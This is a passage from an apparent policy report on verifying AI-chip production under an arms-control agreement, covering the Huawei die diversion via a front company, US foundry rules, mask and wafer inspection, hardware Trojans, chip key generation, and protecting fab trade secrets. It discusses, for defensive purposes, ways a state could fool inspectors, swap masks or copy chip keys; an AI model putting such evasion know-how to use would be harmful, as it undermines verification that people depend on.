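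An August letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) values the wafers at roughly $500 million and dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024. That works out to about $250 for each die Huawei obtained. The letter calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says TSMC faces a potential $1 billion penalty.

The false information was in the customer's file, so satellite images, electricity records and even a perfect register of lithography machines would not have helped. TSMC's fab was declared, its machines were where they should have been, and the company could account for every wafer. The customer, Sophgo, is affiliated with Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines, so a large order for custom chips may not have looked odd.

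The fab had the layout, and an engineer who checked it might have recognised a large processor full of circuits for multiplying matrices. But according to the letter, the rules at the time let a Chinese firm or its front company lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its final user. A finished product eventually exposed the scheme. Under an agreement, inspectors could buy or seize AI chips, take a few apart and ask the fab that made each die who ordered it. This method catches violations late, as in this case, where Huawei already had the dies, and it does not work if the chips stay inside a closed military data centre.

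Memory purchases might not have raised suspicion either. CSIS also reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production. If inspectors began counting HBM sales only after that, they would miss the stockpile, so the first inventory under an agreement has to include memory already in storage.

### The US foundry due diligence rule

The US responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. A fab or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip, and needs a licence unless it can show otherwise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes several ways to show this under the rule as issued. A designer that had passed US vetting could vouch for its own chip. Otherwise the fab, if it did the packaging, or an approved packaging company could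 confirm that the chip had fewer transistors than a limit of 30 to 40 billion, which depended on the year and on whether the package contained HBM.

The packager matters because dies that are each under a transistor limit can be joined into a package that exceeds it. For example, two dies with 20 billion transistors each would pass a limit of 30 billion, but a package containing both would not.

For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule had any force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that this decision had accidentally removed the requirement the foundry rule depended on. The House committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that TSMC and other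 fabs had, to the committee's knowledge, kept following the rule, but he asked the Commerce Department to confirm that it still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, keeps the foundry presumption and leaves unvetted designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also adds licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. 이 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper ETNews that one target is the fast route through approved packagers, which Chinese firms could use by setting up shell companies in third countries. The rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

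Which routes remain open depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), and a front company would lie about this. The rule makes fabs investigate their customers more thoroughly, but it does not put an independent inspector in the fab to check the answers. Treaty negotiators could still borrow the presumption that every large chip below a certain node is an AI chip until someone proves otherwise, because applying it is much easier than picking out the AI chips from thousands of products.

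### AI chips from older processes

If inspectors watched every fab at 7 nm and below, a state could try to use large numbers of older chips instead. Nvidia's published figures give a rough idea of what this would require. The last column assumes 45 working dies per wafer for each type of chip.

| Chip | Process | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power | Chips to match one H100 | Power to match one H100 | Wafers to match 100,000 H100s |
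|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | TSMC 4N | 989 | 700 W | 1 | 700 W | 2,200 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 3.2 | 1,270 W | 7,000 |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 7.9 | 2,370 W | 17,600 |

Matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take 791,000 V100s, and the chips would draw 237 MW instead of 70 MW. At 8 cents per kWh, the extra electricity would cost about $117 million a year, which would not deter a state that badly wanted the computing power. The V100s would also require about eight times as many wafers, but a 12 nm fab that processed 20,000 wafers a month could make the chips in under four weeks. Connecting that many chips so that they work together would be harder, and a cluster that size would be difficult to hide.

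Old chips fall further behind as new ones improve. Matching one B200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, would take about 18 V100s and more than five times the power. But the V100 is a 2017 design, and an engineer designing for the same 12 nm process today could probably do better by leaving out everything that AI doesn't need.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit shows how much a chip's design matters. It was made at 28 nm and performed 92 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, using 75 W. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion at that precision, so 22 of the old chips would match its peak speed while using only 2.3 times the power. But they would spend most of their time waiting for data, because their combined memory bandwidth was less than a quarter of an H100's. They were also built only to run models, not to train them. A new 28 nm chip with HBM would have more bandwidth, but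 its maker would have to buy the HBM, and inspectors could notice the purchase.

A reasonable threshold for continuous wafer accounting is therefore 16/14 nm, the same as in the US rule. Below it, a few thousand wafers diverted from an ordinary production line could supply a serious AI cluster. The US limit of 30 billion transistors would be too loose for a treaty, because a V100, with 21 billion, falls under it. Inspectors would need to add up the computing power of many chips as well as check each one.

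At 28 nm and 22 nm, permanent inspectors would probably not be worth the cost. Instead, the Prover could declare its capacity, and inspectors could visit occasionally to look for large dies in high volumes, especially those to be packaged with HBM. Neither threshold should rest on the node name alone. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, relabelled a 17 or 18.5 nm process as 19 nm, and that a new US measurement method then put the unchanged process outside the controls.

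### How long supply will stay concentrated

Ansari argues that hardware monitoring is practical only while a few companies make advanced chips, and that this period may be short. Some of the proposed monitoring would have to be built into the chips. It would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

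China may have its own EUV machines by then. Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, although a team that copies a proven machine should be faster.

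Chip supply could also become less concentrated without EUV. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, more than half as many as it allegedly got from TSMC over two years. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese fabs install domestic machines beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both so the domestic suppliers can learn from the results. Export controls may be speeding this up. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict push the rival to develop its own industry sooner.

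Ansari's claim is strongest for monitoring that one side carries out alone. The United States can learn a lot about Chinese fabs from ASML, Nikon and American equipment makers because China doesn't control their records. It will learn less as Chinese suppliers replace them. A mutual agreement would depend less on a few companies supplying most of the equipment, since China could open its toolmakers to inspectors and register their machines too. Inspecting more sites would be more expensive but still possible.

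But the Verifier would lose an independent source. A Chinese toolmaker's sales records would come from the Prover's own side, so inspectors would have to count machines and parts at the toolmaker's factory, just as they count wafers at a fab. Foreign suppliers still know where they delivered most of the immersion machines that China's advanced fabs rely on. A register started today from their delivery records would have a fairly reliable opening count, which will be harder to compile once domestic machines are widely used.

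## Checking that the fab and packaging plant build the agreed design

A plant could print a different circuit from the agreed one even if every lithography machine is on the register and the accounts for wafers and dies balance. Inspectors who wait for the finished chip have to look for the change under dozens of layers. During production, each layer is on the surface for a time, and the masks are in the building. Checks at this stage are more intrusive, but they can catch some changes that an ordinary electron microscope would miss in the finished chip.

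### Deciding how strictly to check each chip

Ilhan and colleagues start from a threat model that covers design through manufacturing and highlights the attacks with the largest effects. They want the strictest checks reserved for the most critical chips, and they want neutral third parties to do the verifying, with data-sharing methods that keep the fab's information private. In an AI agreement, the strictest checks would presumably apply to the guarantee processor, or whichever chip holds the root of trust, because the reports about other chips depend on it. The AI processor would come next. For an ordinary network chip in the same rack, good purchase records might be enough.

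The US military already sorts its chips this way. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on how much the system relies on the chip and how much national harm would follow if the system failed or an enemy subverted it. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that on 25 August 2026 the agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, in 18 categories, and a guide to the lowest level, the first of three planned guides. Rambus lists the five factors that characterise a threat at that level: access, technology, investment, the value of the effect and how well the attacker can target it. A state that owns the fab has the access, the technology and the money, so negotiators would probably have to start above the lowest level.

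A panel of 27 experts under the US Air Force's chief scientist estimated where an adversary could most easily alter a custom chip. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, gives these ratings:

| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Overall risk to the chip's integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High |
| Checking the design | Medium | Medium-high |
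| Mask making | Low | Medium-low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low |
| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing the finished silicon | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High |

The panel concluded that extra security for masks and wafers should not be a spending priority. That makes sense for a buyer whose fab shares its interests. A commercial fab measures its production closely because it wants its chips to work, so an outsider would struggle to make a change unnoticed. Under an agreement, the Prover may own the fab, and the engineers who would notice the change could be the ones making it. The two low ratings therefore don't apply under a treaty, although the high ones probably do.

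All of these ratings rest on judgement. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild, which could mean that Trojans are rare or well hidden. They also assumed that the design's owner can be trusted, which rivals would not assume about each other.

### From the layout file to the mask

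Dorschel and colleagues point out that an insider or someone who intercepts the transfer could change the layout file before it reaches the mask maker. Comparing the file's hash on arrival with the hash of the agreed file would reveal the change. But the agreed hash won't match the file used to print the mask, because engineers first add dummy shapes to even out the density of the layers, insert test structures, and distort the pattern to allow for the bending of light. Each step produces a new file with a new hash.

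Inspectors would have to record the hash before and after each step and repeat some of the steps on their own computers. Repeating the optical correction exactly requires the fab's model of its process, which is a trade secret. Inspectors could instead simulate roughly what the mask would print and compare that with the agreed layout. A rough model may be good enough, because inspectors want to know whether a wire is there, not whether it is 2 nm too wide.

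SEMI describes using signatures and hashes to bind design files, manufacturing records and the finished silicon into one chain of trust. These methods can link the files to each other, but someone still has to inspect a mask or a wafer to confirm that the silicon matches the records.

The mask is the better of the two to inspect, because it carries the pattern at four times its final size and prints every wafer in the run. Mask makers already inspect for defects, either by comparing two copies of the die on one mask or by comparing the mask with its data file. Only the second method would expose a deliberate change, since a saboteur would alter every copy. The first method also can't be used for an 800 mm² processor, because one die nearly fills the mask. If a design needs 50 masks and each takes three hours to inspect, one machine can check the set in just over six days. A busy fab might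 keep three copies of each mask, and checking them all would take about 19 days.

Inspecting masks can also catch some of the doping changes that are hard to see in a finished chip. Masks determine which transistors receive which impurity, so if a saboteur altered a mask to reverse the doping of a few transistors, the mask would have an opening in the wrong place. Doping masks should be fairly easy to inspect because they are among the coarser ones in the set. It would be a mistake for an inspector short of time to skip them in favour of the dense wiring layers.

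### Making sure the fab uses the inspected masks

A fab could pass the inspection and then load a different mask. A lithography machine that prints 150 wafers an hour finishes a box of 25 in ten minutes. At 60 dies per wafer, using the wrong mask for that long would alter 1,500 dies, so a daily visit to the mask store would not be enough. Inspectors could seal the mask carriers, put cameras on the store and compare the store's log with each lithography machine's log. They would have to inspect a mask again whenever it returns from cleaning or repair.

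*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger control for the plant that makes guarantee processors. Where feasible, the plant's machines would produce only the agreed design unless a representative of the international body authorised another. For example, a lithography machine could reject any mask not on an approved list.

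Such a lock would check the mask's label and not its pattern, so the inspections and seals would still be necessary. The lock would also depend on the machine's software, which service engineers can change. It is better suited to a production line that makes a single chip than to a large commercial fab, which makes thousands of products.

That restriction may matter less than it seems, because security chips are small. Suppose the world needs one for each of its roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. If a wafer holds 6,500 dies of 10 mm² and 90% of them work, about 3,400 wafers would be enough. A fab with a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month could start them all in ten days. Inspectors could therefore lock and watch one line until the last of these wafers came out, and leave the fab alone for the rest of the year.

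### Process settings and production records

Each machine also follows a recipe of temperatures, gas flows, doses and times. Fabs adjust these constantly, so an inspector cannot require fixed values, but the two sides could agree on a permitted range for each. Changing a setting usually affects the whole wafer, so it is a poor way to insert a particular circuit. It could still weaken one kind of component everywhere, such as the noise source that a chip uses to generate random numbers. Fabs measure small test structures in the gaps between the dies. These measurements would reveal a wrong dose across the wafer, but they are of little use for detecting a change confined to one part of a die.

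Through its Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance effort, the US defence department has tried to make more use of the records that fabs keep. Independent analysts check them for signs such as an unexplained delay, a batch that the fab treated differently from the others, or more chips than the customer ordered. The department's older Trusted Foundry scheme relies mainly on staff with security clearances. Coleman says it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that these people have not subverted production.

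A pilot tested the newer approach on three military chips, two made on Intel's 16 nm-class process and one on GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. The fabs were already collecting all the data the analysts wanted, apart from the country of origin. But the data came in different formats, and sharing proprietary information was a major barrier. Reviewing all the data was also daunting. For example, in a fab with 5,000 steps per wafer and 400 boxes a month, flagging only the slowest 0.1% of steps would produce five alarms per box, or 2,000 a month, nearly all of them false.

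Under a treaty, the Prover writes the records, so a fab that secretly swaps a mask can also edit the log. Inspectors would need some measurements of their own, such as exposure counts from sealed instruments or footage from cameras that record when boxes move.

### Comparing measurements with the layout

During production, fabs use electron microscopes to measure the width of lines on the wafer. *ML-Enabled Assured Microelectronics Manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the University of Southern California, describes how to use these measurements to look for swapped or added masks. The fab takes pictures of each layer as it is finished, and software assembles them into an image of the layer. The software then removes the optical corrections, stacks the layers into a three-dimensional model and compares it with the original design, and the wafer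 passes only if the two match.

This would avoid delayering and leave the wafer intact, but the fab's pictures would show only a small part of the die. If a fab took 1,000 pictures of a layer, each 2 µm square, they would cover 0.004 mm², or one part in 200,000 of an 800 mm² die. A full image would require far more pictures than the fab needs for its own purposes.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that a neural network could sharpen coarse images and fill in missing regions. Sharpening may be all right, but filling in is dangerous because a network trained on genuine layouts will tend to fill a gap with the agreed circuit, even if the chip has a Trojan there that nobody photographed. Inspectors should count any region without a real image as unchecked.

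The fab's ordinary defect inspection can't replace a check against the agreed design, because it often compares neighbouring dies on the wafer, and an altered mask changes them all in the same way.

### Pulling wafers during production

Inspectors could take a random wafer off the line and photograph its top layer. The picture would be cleaner than one from a finished chip, because they wouldn't have to etch or polish anything away first. If they chose the wafer just after it left a machine, the Prover would also have no time to replace it.

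If they pull one wafer a month after each of 20 layers, they would take 20 of the 10,000 wafers the example fab finishes each month. This is 0.2% of production, or about 900 good AI dies. Some of those wafers could go back into the line after a short scan, but a scan lasting several days would probably ruin them because many steps have to follow one another within hours.

The work is manageable for a small security chip. At the speed of the published 28 nm test on finished chips, one microscope needs 16 days to photograph one layer of a 10 mm² die. Twenty layers would take one microscope 320 days, or ten microscopes about a month. Photographing a leading-node AI processor would again be impractical without industrial quantities of equipment.

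A wafer pulled after the eighth layer can be used to check only the first eight layers. If the Prover uses an altered mask for the whole run, any wafer pulled after the layer it patterns will carry the change. If the Prover uses the mask for only one box of wafers in 400, a random wafer has a 1 in 400 chance of carrying the change, and the sampling formula for finished chips applies. Pulling wafers also can't detect a change made later to a single die, for instance with a focused ion beam, which engineers use to cut and reconnect wires on prototypes.

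### Building the layers in different plants

In split manufacturing, one plant makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and another adds the wiring above them. The US agency IARPA promoted the idea. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the first plant can be advanced but untrusted, because its staff never see how the parts of the circuit connect. The second plant must be trustworthy but can use older equipment. Researchers have built complex chips this way, including a programmable logic chip.

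The first plant can guess some of the missing wires. Design software places connected cells close together to save time and power, so the plant can start by linking neighbouring cells. In tests on standard circuits with tens of thousands of gates, an attack of this kind recovered 15% of the ordinary connections when the split was at the fourth metal layer, and 32% when it was at the sixth.

Sengupta and colleagues respond by adding gates whose behaviour depends on 128 secret bits. Wires in the upper layers set each bit to 0 or 1, and the first plant sees the gates but not the wires. The attack's guesses were right for about half of these bits, no better than chance. The average overheads, calculated from computer layouts using a 45 nm cell library, were as follows.

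| Split at | Chip area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth metal layer | 10% smaller | 20% more | 6% more |
| Sixth metal layer | 9% smaller | 15% more | 7% more |

The chips got smaller because the method removes some logic and restores its function through the secret bits. On very small circuits, the overhead can be much higher. One circuit in a common test set needed 35% more area and 70% more power.

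The method is poorly suited to an arms-control agreement, though, because it relies on keeping the circuit secret from the first plant. Sengupta and colleagues set aside the case of an attacker who already has the full netlist and wants to insert a Trojan. If both states have agreed on the design, the Prover is in that attacker's position. The Verifier could keep the 128 bits to itself, but then the Prover would be using a chip with a part it could not examine.

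Splitting would still have some value. The Verifier's plant could photograph the top layer of each arriving wafer before covering it, and the Prover would not control the upper wiring. But the Prover could hide a complete Trojan in the transistors and lower layers, and if the chips failed, each plant could blame the other. At a leading node, the fourth metal layer may also be too fine for an older plant to print, in which case the split would have to move higher and the Prover would make more of the circuit.

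A designer can also leave less empty space on the chip for a saboteur to add circuits. *SCARF* (2024) describes filling the empty parts of the layout with detection circuits. A saboteur who wanted that space would have to remove a working circuit, and a test might then reveal that it was missing. Unlike split manufacturing, this doesn't depend entirely on keeping the design secret.

### Wafer test

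When the wafer is complete, the plant tests each die electrically. A dishonest tester could change the test program to pass altered dies.

Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, ideally the international body, several member states, or both. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites. If there are four sites and a saboteur controls one, the chance that ten altered chips all go there is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The chips have to be randomly assigned after the wafers are cut into dies, because otherwise all the dies on a wafer would go to the same site.

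This protects well against a corrupt tester but does little against a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a rare signal, since an honest tester would probably also pass a chip containing one.

Testing a chip thoroughly requires the scan chain, which could also expose a secret key. The plant should therefore test the chip, then permanently disable the scan chain, and only then create the key.

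### Packaging

The packaging plant could substitute a die, add one, or change the wiring that joins the processor to its memory. Coleman rates packaging as high-risk, yet the US pilot stopped before that stage. According to Rambus, NSA's August 2026 guidance mainly covers single-die packages, with multi-chip and 3D packages outside its primary scope. A top AI chip is outside that scope because it combines one or two processor dies with several stacks of HBM.

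A package is in some respects easier to inspect than a die. The joints between dies are often tens of micrometres wide, and commercial X-ray scanners can resolve 1 µm or better, so an additional die should show up. The slice of silicon under the dies normally contains only wiring and perhaps simple parts such as capacitors, so an inspector who found transistors there could report a problem without working out what they did. The HBM is harder to inspect because each stack sits on a die that contains logic, and that die would need its own mask and wafer checks at the memory maker.

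A substitute die of the right size might pass the X-ray. Inspectors could read each die's electronic identifier before and after packaging, but a saboteur could copy an identifier. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that several industry groups have defined stronger identity schemes, which use unchangeable physical identifiers and outside certificate authorities, but that companies have adopted them unevenly.

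### Why a perfect chip can still lie about its use

According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users of the protected areas in today's processors have to trust that the design is secure, that the manufacturer followed it, and that nobody leaked the root of trust during production. The checks on masks, wafers and packages all concern the second assumption.

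A chip signs reports about its software with its private key. According to Flashbots, the plant records the matching public key in a registry during manufacturing, and a checking service issues a certificate if the signature matches that key.

An employee who copied a chip's private key at the test plant could use an ordinary computer to report that the chip was idle while the real chip trained a forbidden model. The theft would be easy because each key is only 32 bytes, so the keys for 450,000 chips take up about 14 megabytes.

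The risk depends on where the keys come from. If a factory computer generates the keys and writes them into the chips, whoever controls the computer can keep a copy. Companies reduce this risk with hardened key servers, but a rival state would have to trust the people who set up the servers.

A chip can instead generate the key itself from electrical noise and release only the public half, so no person or factory computer has to handle the secret. This is a large improvement, but security then depends on the noise source. If someone has rigged the source so that the key depends on only 32 unpredictable bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer that tries a million a second can go through them all in 72 minutes. Statistical tests may miss the flaw because the chip scrambles the bits before use, which makes the output look random.

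The plant could also cheat by registering an ordinary computer's public key under the chip's name. To catch this, inspectors should ask each chip to sign a fresh random number at a site the plant doesn't control. A chip whose real key isn't in the registry would fail.

Joint control would deal with the rigged noise source. Each state supplies a secret random number, and the chip combines both numbers with its own to make the key:

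key = hash(chip's number, state A's number, state B's number)

An attacker now has to know all three numbers. Even if state A built the chip and can predict the chip's number, it does not know state B's. But each state has to enter its number without the other reading it, which is awkward in a plant full of one side's equipment. A Trojan that leaks the finished key would also defeat the scheme.

Another option is to give each chip two keys, one controlled by each state, and accept only reports signed with both. A state that had copied one key could not forge a report by itself. This also protects the Prover, because a Verifier with the only key could fabricate evidence of a violation. Under either arrangement, the chip's owner could later try to extract the keys by physical attack, so the chip would still need protection against tampering.

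ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, provides a precedent for creating a key in front of witnesses. It holds ceremonies with participants from several countries to manage the system's master key. But ICANN handles very few keys, while a chip plant would have to handle hundreds of thousands a month.

### Transport and the people watching

Chips move between the fab, the test sites, the packaging plant and the customer, and someone could swap them on the way. Aarne and Petrie call for highly secure tamper-evident packaging on each journey. They also want a trusted facility to destroy failed devices, so that rejects don't turn up later as spares.

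A chip with a key can identify itself on arrival, so creating the key early, at wafer test, would protect the die during packaging. But the earlier the key is created, the more people handle the chip while it holds the key. The plant could avoid most of this conflict by creating a temporary tracking key at wafer test and the permanent key at the end.

Cameras would cover every facility, and at least one observer from each major bloc could be present at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs watching six sites would need about 60 observers. Aarne and Petrie add background checks on the plant's staff to look for links to intelligence agencies. Observers are good at noticing an unexpected visitor or a box that leaves by the wrong door, but they cannot see what is on a mask.

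Observers might also be corrupted. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, the researcher Hicks warns that spies and pressure on employees would be a problem even at a fab in the United States. Using observers from rival blocs helps, because a saboteur would have to corrupt observers from both.

Aarne and Petrie argue that these measures form largely independent layers. They consider it extremely difficult for an attacker to compromise several machines, the random assignment and a test site, and then hope that no altered chip lands in the final sample. That is probably true for a criminal or a foreign spy, but a state could order its own mask maker, fab and test house to cooperate. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines this kind of cooperation between attackers at different stages. If four independent checks each miss half of all changes,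 about 6% of changes get past all four, but 50% do if a single government order disables three of the checks.

The proposal's best remedy may be its authorised attacks. Teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to compromise production and receive a reward if they succeeded. The results would give both sides some evidence of how well the checks work together, which they cannot get by reasoning about the layers of checks.

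### What fabs already do

Most of these checks build on something that the industry does for its own reasons. Access for a rival is what remains untried.

| Check | In industrial use | Only proposed or tested on a small scale |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Inspection against the data file for defects | Inspection by a rival state against an agreed layout |
| Machines | Access controls, approved recipes and logs | Locks that an international inspector must open |
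| Production records | Automatic collection at modern fabs | Independent searches for tampering, piloted on three US chips |
| Measurements during production | Line widths and defects, usually over small areas | Rebuilding whole layers to find Trojans |
| Wafers pulled from the line | The fab's own quality checks | Random selection by a Verifier |
| Split manufacturing | Not routine for AI chips | Research chips and computer studies |
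| Testing | Outside contractors | Random assignment to sites run by rival states |
| Keys | Factory installation and on-chip generation | Joint generation by rival states in large volumes |
| Transport | Seals and tracking | Joint custody from fab to customer |

The right mix of checks depends on the age of the fab. Coleman found that leading-edge fabs are so automated that adding human controls would be costly and achieve little, while searching the records of an old fab without automation would add little. A guarantee processor from an older trailing-node plant would therefore need mask inspections, observers and pulled wafers. For an AI processor from a leading-node fab, inspectors would have to rely more on masks and records.

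Even a friendly customer can have trouble getting the files it needs. When the US military commissioned new chips for its GPS receivers, it required the contractors to hand over all their design information. The files lacked some important blocks that the contractors had licensed from other companies, and confidentiality agreements made them hard to obtain. According to Coleman, this limited the government's ability to rebuild and independently verify the design.

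## Protecting trade secrets during fab inspections

The contractors who could not hand over every design file for the GPS chips were working for a friendly customer. A leading-node fab has much stronger reasons to withhold information from a rival state's inspectors, because nearly every check involves something that the fab or one of its customers wants to keep secret.

| Secret | Who wants to hide it | Check that would expose it | What the inspector needs to know |
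|---|---|---|---|
| Process settings | Fab | Comparing machine recipes with the agreed ranges | Whether the settings stayed in range |
| Yield | Fab | Reconciling wafers with good dies, retesting scrap | Whether any working dies are missing |
| Tool configuration | Fab and its toolmakers | Walking the production line with the machine register | Which machines are there and how much they print |
| Optical corrections | Fab | Comparing masks with the layout | Whether the mask prints the agreed circuit |
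| Chip layout | Customer | Mask inspection, delayering, design review | Whether the chip matches the agreed design |
| Customer orders | Fab and customers | Searching for AI chips under false names | Whether large dies went to declared buyers |

The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives chemical plants a similar list, which states the purpose of each record that inspectors usually request. For example, inspectors use batch records to cross-check the plant's record-keeping. If a fab knew why inspectors wanted a record, it could offer a less revealing one that served the same purpose.

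Some proposals would expose more than one secret at a time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to evaluate chip designs and run tests throughout the design process, so they would see the layout long before a mask existed. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international representative authorise any design change on a locked production line. This reveals little on a line that makes only security chips, but at a commercial fab the representative would learn about every new product.

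A successful inspection can also reveal a fab's yield, which is a trade secret. Anyone who knows how many wafers the fab finished, how many dies each held and how many of those worked can calculate it. The fab could obscure its yield by combining the figures for several products, but this would also make it easier to hide dies.

### Why companies and governments would resist

Harack and colleagues argued in July 2025 that mutual verification of leading-node production may be politically infeasible. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets that inspections could reveal, and their home states would see such a leak as a major economic and even military risk. Harack and colleagues therefore expect intense opposition unless someone finds a way to verify production without revealing the secrets.

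No one yet knows whether a fab can prove that it followed a chip's design without revealing how it made the chip. A good method for doing this would let states build verification mechanisms into the fastest chips, instead of relying on simpler chips that are easier to inspect.

Even allies object to sharing this kind of information. In 2023 the US Commerce Department asked companies applying for chip subsidies to provide expected yields and prices, and South Korean companies and officials complained.

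Harack and colleagues are much less worried about inspectors in data centres than in fabs, because data-centre inspectors would see little beyond the building, chips and cables they came to check. In a fab, the choice and arrangement of the machines is itself valuable information. The paper advises states to keep military hardware away from AI infrastructure so that inspectors don't see it. A fab that makes both AI chips and military chips could move the military work to another building, although duplicating a leading-node line would be very expensive.

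### Managed access

Chemical companies have trade secrets too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention protects them through managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors may see in each place. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can request at a suspicious site in another. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a certain share of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

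Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, names eight countries that had held trial inspections. British officials concluded from theirs that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access if the host prepared carefully. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. These exercises used teams of about ten, and at the time no state had requested a real challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, a poster from about 2014, still reports none.

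Routine inspections have provided much more experience with protecting trade secrets. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to identify their confidential information beforehand, and Singapore Customs explains that government officers act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the company.

Managed access would work well for some tasks at a fab. Inspectors could read a lithography machine's serial number while a cover hid the rest of the machine. They would still learn how many machines there were, and probably what kind, from their size and position. Other tasks depend on information the host may hide. Much of the evidence about masks, yields and settings is in the fab's computers, so logging off those computers would protect the secrets but also prevent inspectors from checking the evidence.

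Inspecting only a random sample of the machines limits what inspectors see, but it also lowers the chance of detection. If two of a fab's 40 lithography machines have false logs, inspectors who examine ten at random have a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two.

The convention's timetable would also need to change. With 12 hours' notice, followed by up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site, a host could have five days to prepare. That is probably too short to remove a secret production line, but putting the right mask back takes only minutes. The rules also exempt people and private cars from inspection as they leave the site, and either could be carrying hidden dies.

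### Instruments that answer yes or no

A state can also use instruments that measure sensitive details but report only the result of the check to inspectors. For sensitive data centres, the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The same trade-off could make sense at a fab.

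Chemical inspectors already use such an instrument, which separates a sample into its compounds and measures a pattern for each one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), "blinding" software compares these patterns with a library of banned chemicals and related compounds. It counts any match above 80% as an identification and displays only the compound the inspectors are looking for. Forman and Gregg's *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (2014) counts 68 sampling missions at one class of chemical plant by July 2014, with plant staff collecting the samples.

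According to the OPCW poster, restricting the analysis can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. False positives can also damage the credibility of the results, and the software can't recognise a banned chemical that isn't in its library. A fab instrument that looked for known AI chips would likewise fail to recognise an unfamiliar design.

Nuclear warheads are a harder case, because the radiation they give off can reveal how they are built. From 1996 to 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers. These are closed systems that measure the radiation, compare it with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and show only a green or red light. The specialists built prototypes, but the two countries never used them to verify warheads under a treaty. Britain and Norway later built a simpler version together.

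Physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check a warhead without recording the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 400 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The owner secretly preloads them with 600 and 300, so if the warhead is genuine, both detectors read 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about its shape. To stop the owner from choosing false preloads, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors to use on a trusted warhead and which on the suspect one. The team demonstrated the method in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads.

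One-word answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can ask enough questions. If an instrument reported whether a fab's yield was above any figure the inspectors chose, they could start at 50% and keep halving the range. Seven questions would narrow the yield to within one percentage point. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

### Checking a mask without keeping the image

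Suppose both states have reviewed a chip's layout in a controlled room and recorded its hash, but the file stays with the Prover. An inspector now wants to know whether a mask in the fab matches that layout. The check could go as follows:

1. The inspector picks a mask, and the Prover puts it in a scanner connected to a sealed computer that has no network connection or permanent storage.
2. The Prover loads the layout file and the fab's model of how light bends during printing.
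3. The computer checks the file against the recorded hash, scans the mask, calculates what it would print and compares the result with the layout.
4. The computer prints the mask's serial number, the layout's hash and either "match" or "no match".
5. With both sides watching, an operator cuts the power and so erases the memory.

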